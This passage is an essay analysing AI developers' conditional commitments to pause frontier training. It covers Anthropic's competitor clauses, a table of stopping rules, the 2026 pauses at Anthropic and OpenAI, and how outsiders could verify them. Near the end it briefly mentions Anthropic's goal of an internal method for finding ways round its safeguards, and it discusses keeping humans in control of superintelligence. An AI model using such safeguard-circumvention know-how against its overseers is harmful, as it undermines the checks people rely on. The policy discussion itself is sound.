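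GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about constraints is better, on balance, than keeping commitments that a company won't honour in practice. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. Rivals can't base their decisions on a promise that everyone expects a company to break, but withdrawing the promise makes it easier for other companies to withdraw theirs.

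If every developer adopted Anthropic's two promises, a group of careful developers would have to stay careful. But a group of careless developers, with none clearly ahead, would have no duty to delay, and each would still be keeping its promises. The appendix therefore has the same weakness as the conditional rule for Regan's two buttons, which people also satisfy when nobody pushes.

The second promise also requires more agreement than necessary. It applies only if *every* competitor at the frontier is careful, so one reckless company releases all the others. But two of three developers can lower the risk a good deal by stopping together, as the example in the last section showed. A promise to hold back once a stated number of rivals, or certain named rivals, do the same would cover that case.

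So Anthropic's split works as a conditional rule when the company is well ahead or all its close rivals are careful, but as an exemption when a close rival is careless. One can defend the exemption with the replacement argument, but that is a defence of going ahead alone, and Anthropic doesn't strengthen it by recommending a stricter rule to everybody.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would like him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who matters. His answer would separate the two tests. Calling a pause infeasible is a prediction about other people, which can excuse one company from stopping alone, but calling it undesirable is a judgment about the rule itself. If Amodei would reject a pause even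 with everyone in it, then rivals aren't his main reason for continuing.

Amodei also says he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or why he would find out in time if he were wrong. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic wrote a second framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, so anyone assessing Anthropic's commitments needs to check which document contains them.

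### Who stops first

A company that is willing to stop under some conditions could adopt any of three rules:

| Rule | If every company follows it | If one company never stops |
|---|---|---|
| "I stop only if all the others stop" | Either all stop or all continue | Nobody has to stop |
| "I stop first and invite the others" | All stop | All the others stop, at least for a time |
| "I stop unless a rival is close" | Only a company with a clear lead stops | The leader stops only while that company is far behind |

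A company that promises to stop only if all its competitors stop doesn't risk falling behind by keeping its promise. A company that expects never to have to stop can therefore make the promise as easily as one that wants to stop, so rivals learn little from it. The promise becomes useful when the companies have a way to stop at the same time, such as a treaty or a law.

A policy of stopping unless a rival is close requires caution when it puts a company at the least disadvantage. Companies are therefore more likely to keep it, but it lapses in a close race, where *Racing to the Precipice* found that leaders cut safety the most. It also lets a careless rival end the leader's pause by catching up. Anthropic's first promise to delay is a policy of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unless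 a few months counts as a significant lead, the promise will seldom require Anthropic to delay.

The obvious objection to stopping first is that nobody else may follow. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) argues that stopping alone is a bad bet for a company that thinks things would go well about 80% of the time if it moves quickly, but only 60% of the time if somebody else does.

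Whether a company should stop depends on how likely it is to be first and whether it can start again. Suppose it has an even chance of being first, so the risk is 30% if it continues. If it stops for good and the others carry on, the risk is 40%, but stopping might also lead to a lasting agreement that cuts the risk to 5%. Stopping for good is then worth it only if the chance of an agreement is above 29%. A short pause might reduce the company's chance of being first only from 50% to 45%, which would raise the risk to 31% if nobody followed. The pause would then be worth it with a 4% chance of an agreement. The 5% and the effect of the pause are invented, but as long as a short pause raises the risk much less than leaving the race, it is worthwhile at a much lower chance of an agreement. Trying a pause also teaches the company something about its rivals.

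Amodei thinks companies follow each other's responsible practices, which he calls a *Race to the Top*. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. This would link the companies' choices. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

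Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but fears that candidates may cite a practice just to fit in. He mainly objects that Anthropic draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better practices. If even the best practices are far from adequate, as he believes, the improvement in practices doesn't make up for the race towards superintelligence. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

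### What the companies did in 2026

Events in autumn 2026 provided some evidence of whether companies follow a competitor's lead. Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry.

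This is a clear case of one company moving first and a competitor following within weeks. But a company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by stopping, and the promise has been hard to keep. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have let evaluators in without showing them everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company says it did so for safety and security work and at a "real competitive cost". A pause weakens a company's competitive position only if rivals keep going, so OpenAI seems to have stopped without waiting for them.

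Amodei announced in his November essay that Anthropic had itself delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no security incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that Anthropic was moving well over 100 people towards security, alignment and monitoring, and that smaller-scale research would continue. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also held back the general release of some new models.

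Neither of Anthropic's promises about competitors seems to have required the delay. Anthropic had stated explicitly in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it now used that freedom. In this case the company was more cautious than its policy required, which counts against the view that the new policy was simply permission to race. But a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do next time, and it can't predict that from Anthropic's freedom to pause.

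It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's pause influenced Anthropic's. Amodei attributed Anthropic's pause to the company's own standards, and both companies faced similar problems with increasingly capable models, so they might have paused independently.

Anthropic's treatment of self-improving AI is a more precise example of one rule for everybody and another for itself. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build future ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, which is between about a sixth and a quarter of what it asks of everyone. This split seems better than committing to nothing until all others agree, because the company takes on some of the burden now and rivals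 can see exactly what they would be matching. Anthropic could improve on it by saying how much longer it would wait if one or two rivals joined.

### What outsiders can check

The dates behind these pauses are hard for outsiders to verify. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. A commenter on LessWrong wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

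The best evidence that the delay was real is a filing Anthropic made for investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Tech Trenches notes that the filing, dated October 26, already disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model. A false statement there could have legal consequences. The filing doesn't show how much the delay cost. Anthropic released new models on September 22 and November 9, so its customers noticed no gap. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

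Anthropic's published safety goals raise a similar problem. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed one of them almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method for finding ways round its safeguards that would do at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty. This goal is specific and states a comparison, unlike many corporate promises, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result.

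Embedded evaluators could check much of this. They could record when a training run was due to start and when it actually started, confirm that nobody used a new model for capabilities research during the 14 days, and tell other companies whether a rival had kept its word without revealing how its models work. To do this, they would need access that Mowshowitz says they don't yet fully have.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same. According to NDTV Profit, the company complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.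 It wants shared standards so that more cautious companies aren't disadvantaged, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

OpenAI has decided to publish its models' progress in *perplexity*, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. If its competitors did the same and evaluators confirmed the numbers, each company could tell sooner whether another had sped up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint lasts only if companies notice quickly enough when a rival abandons it.
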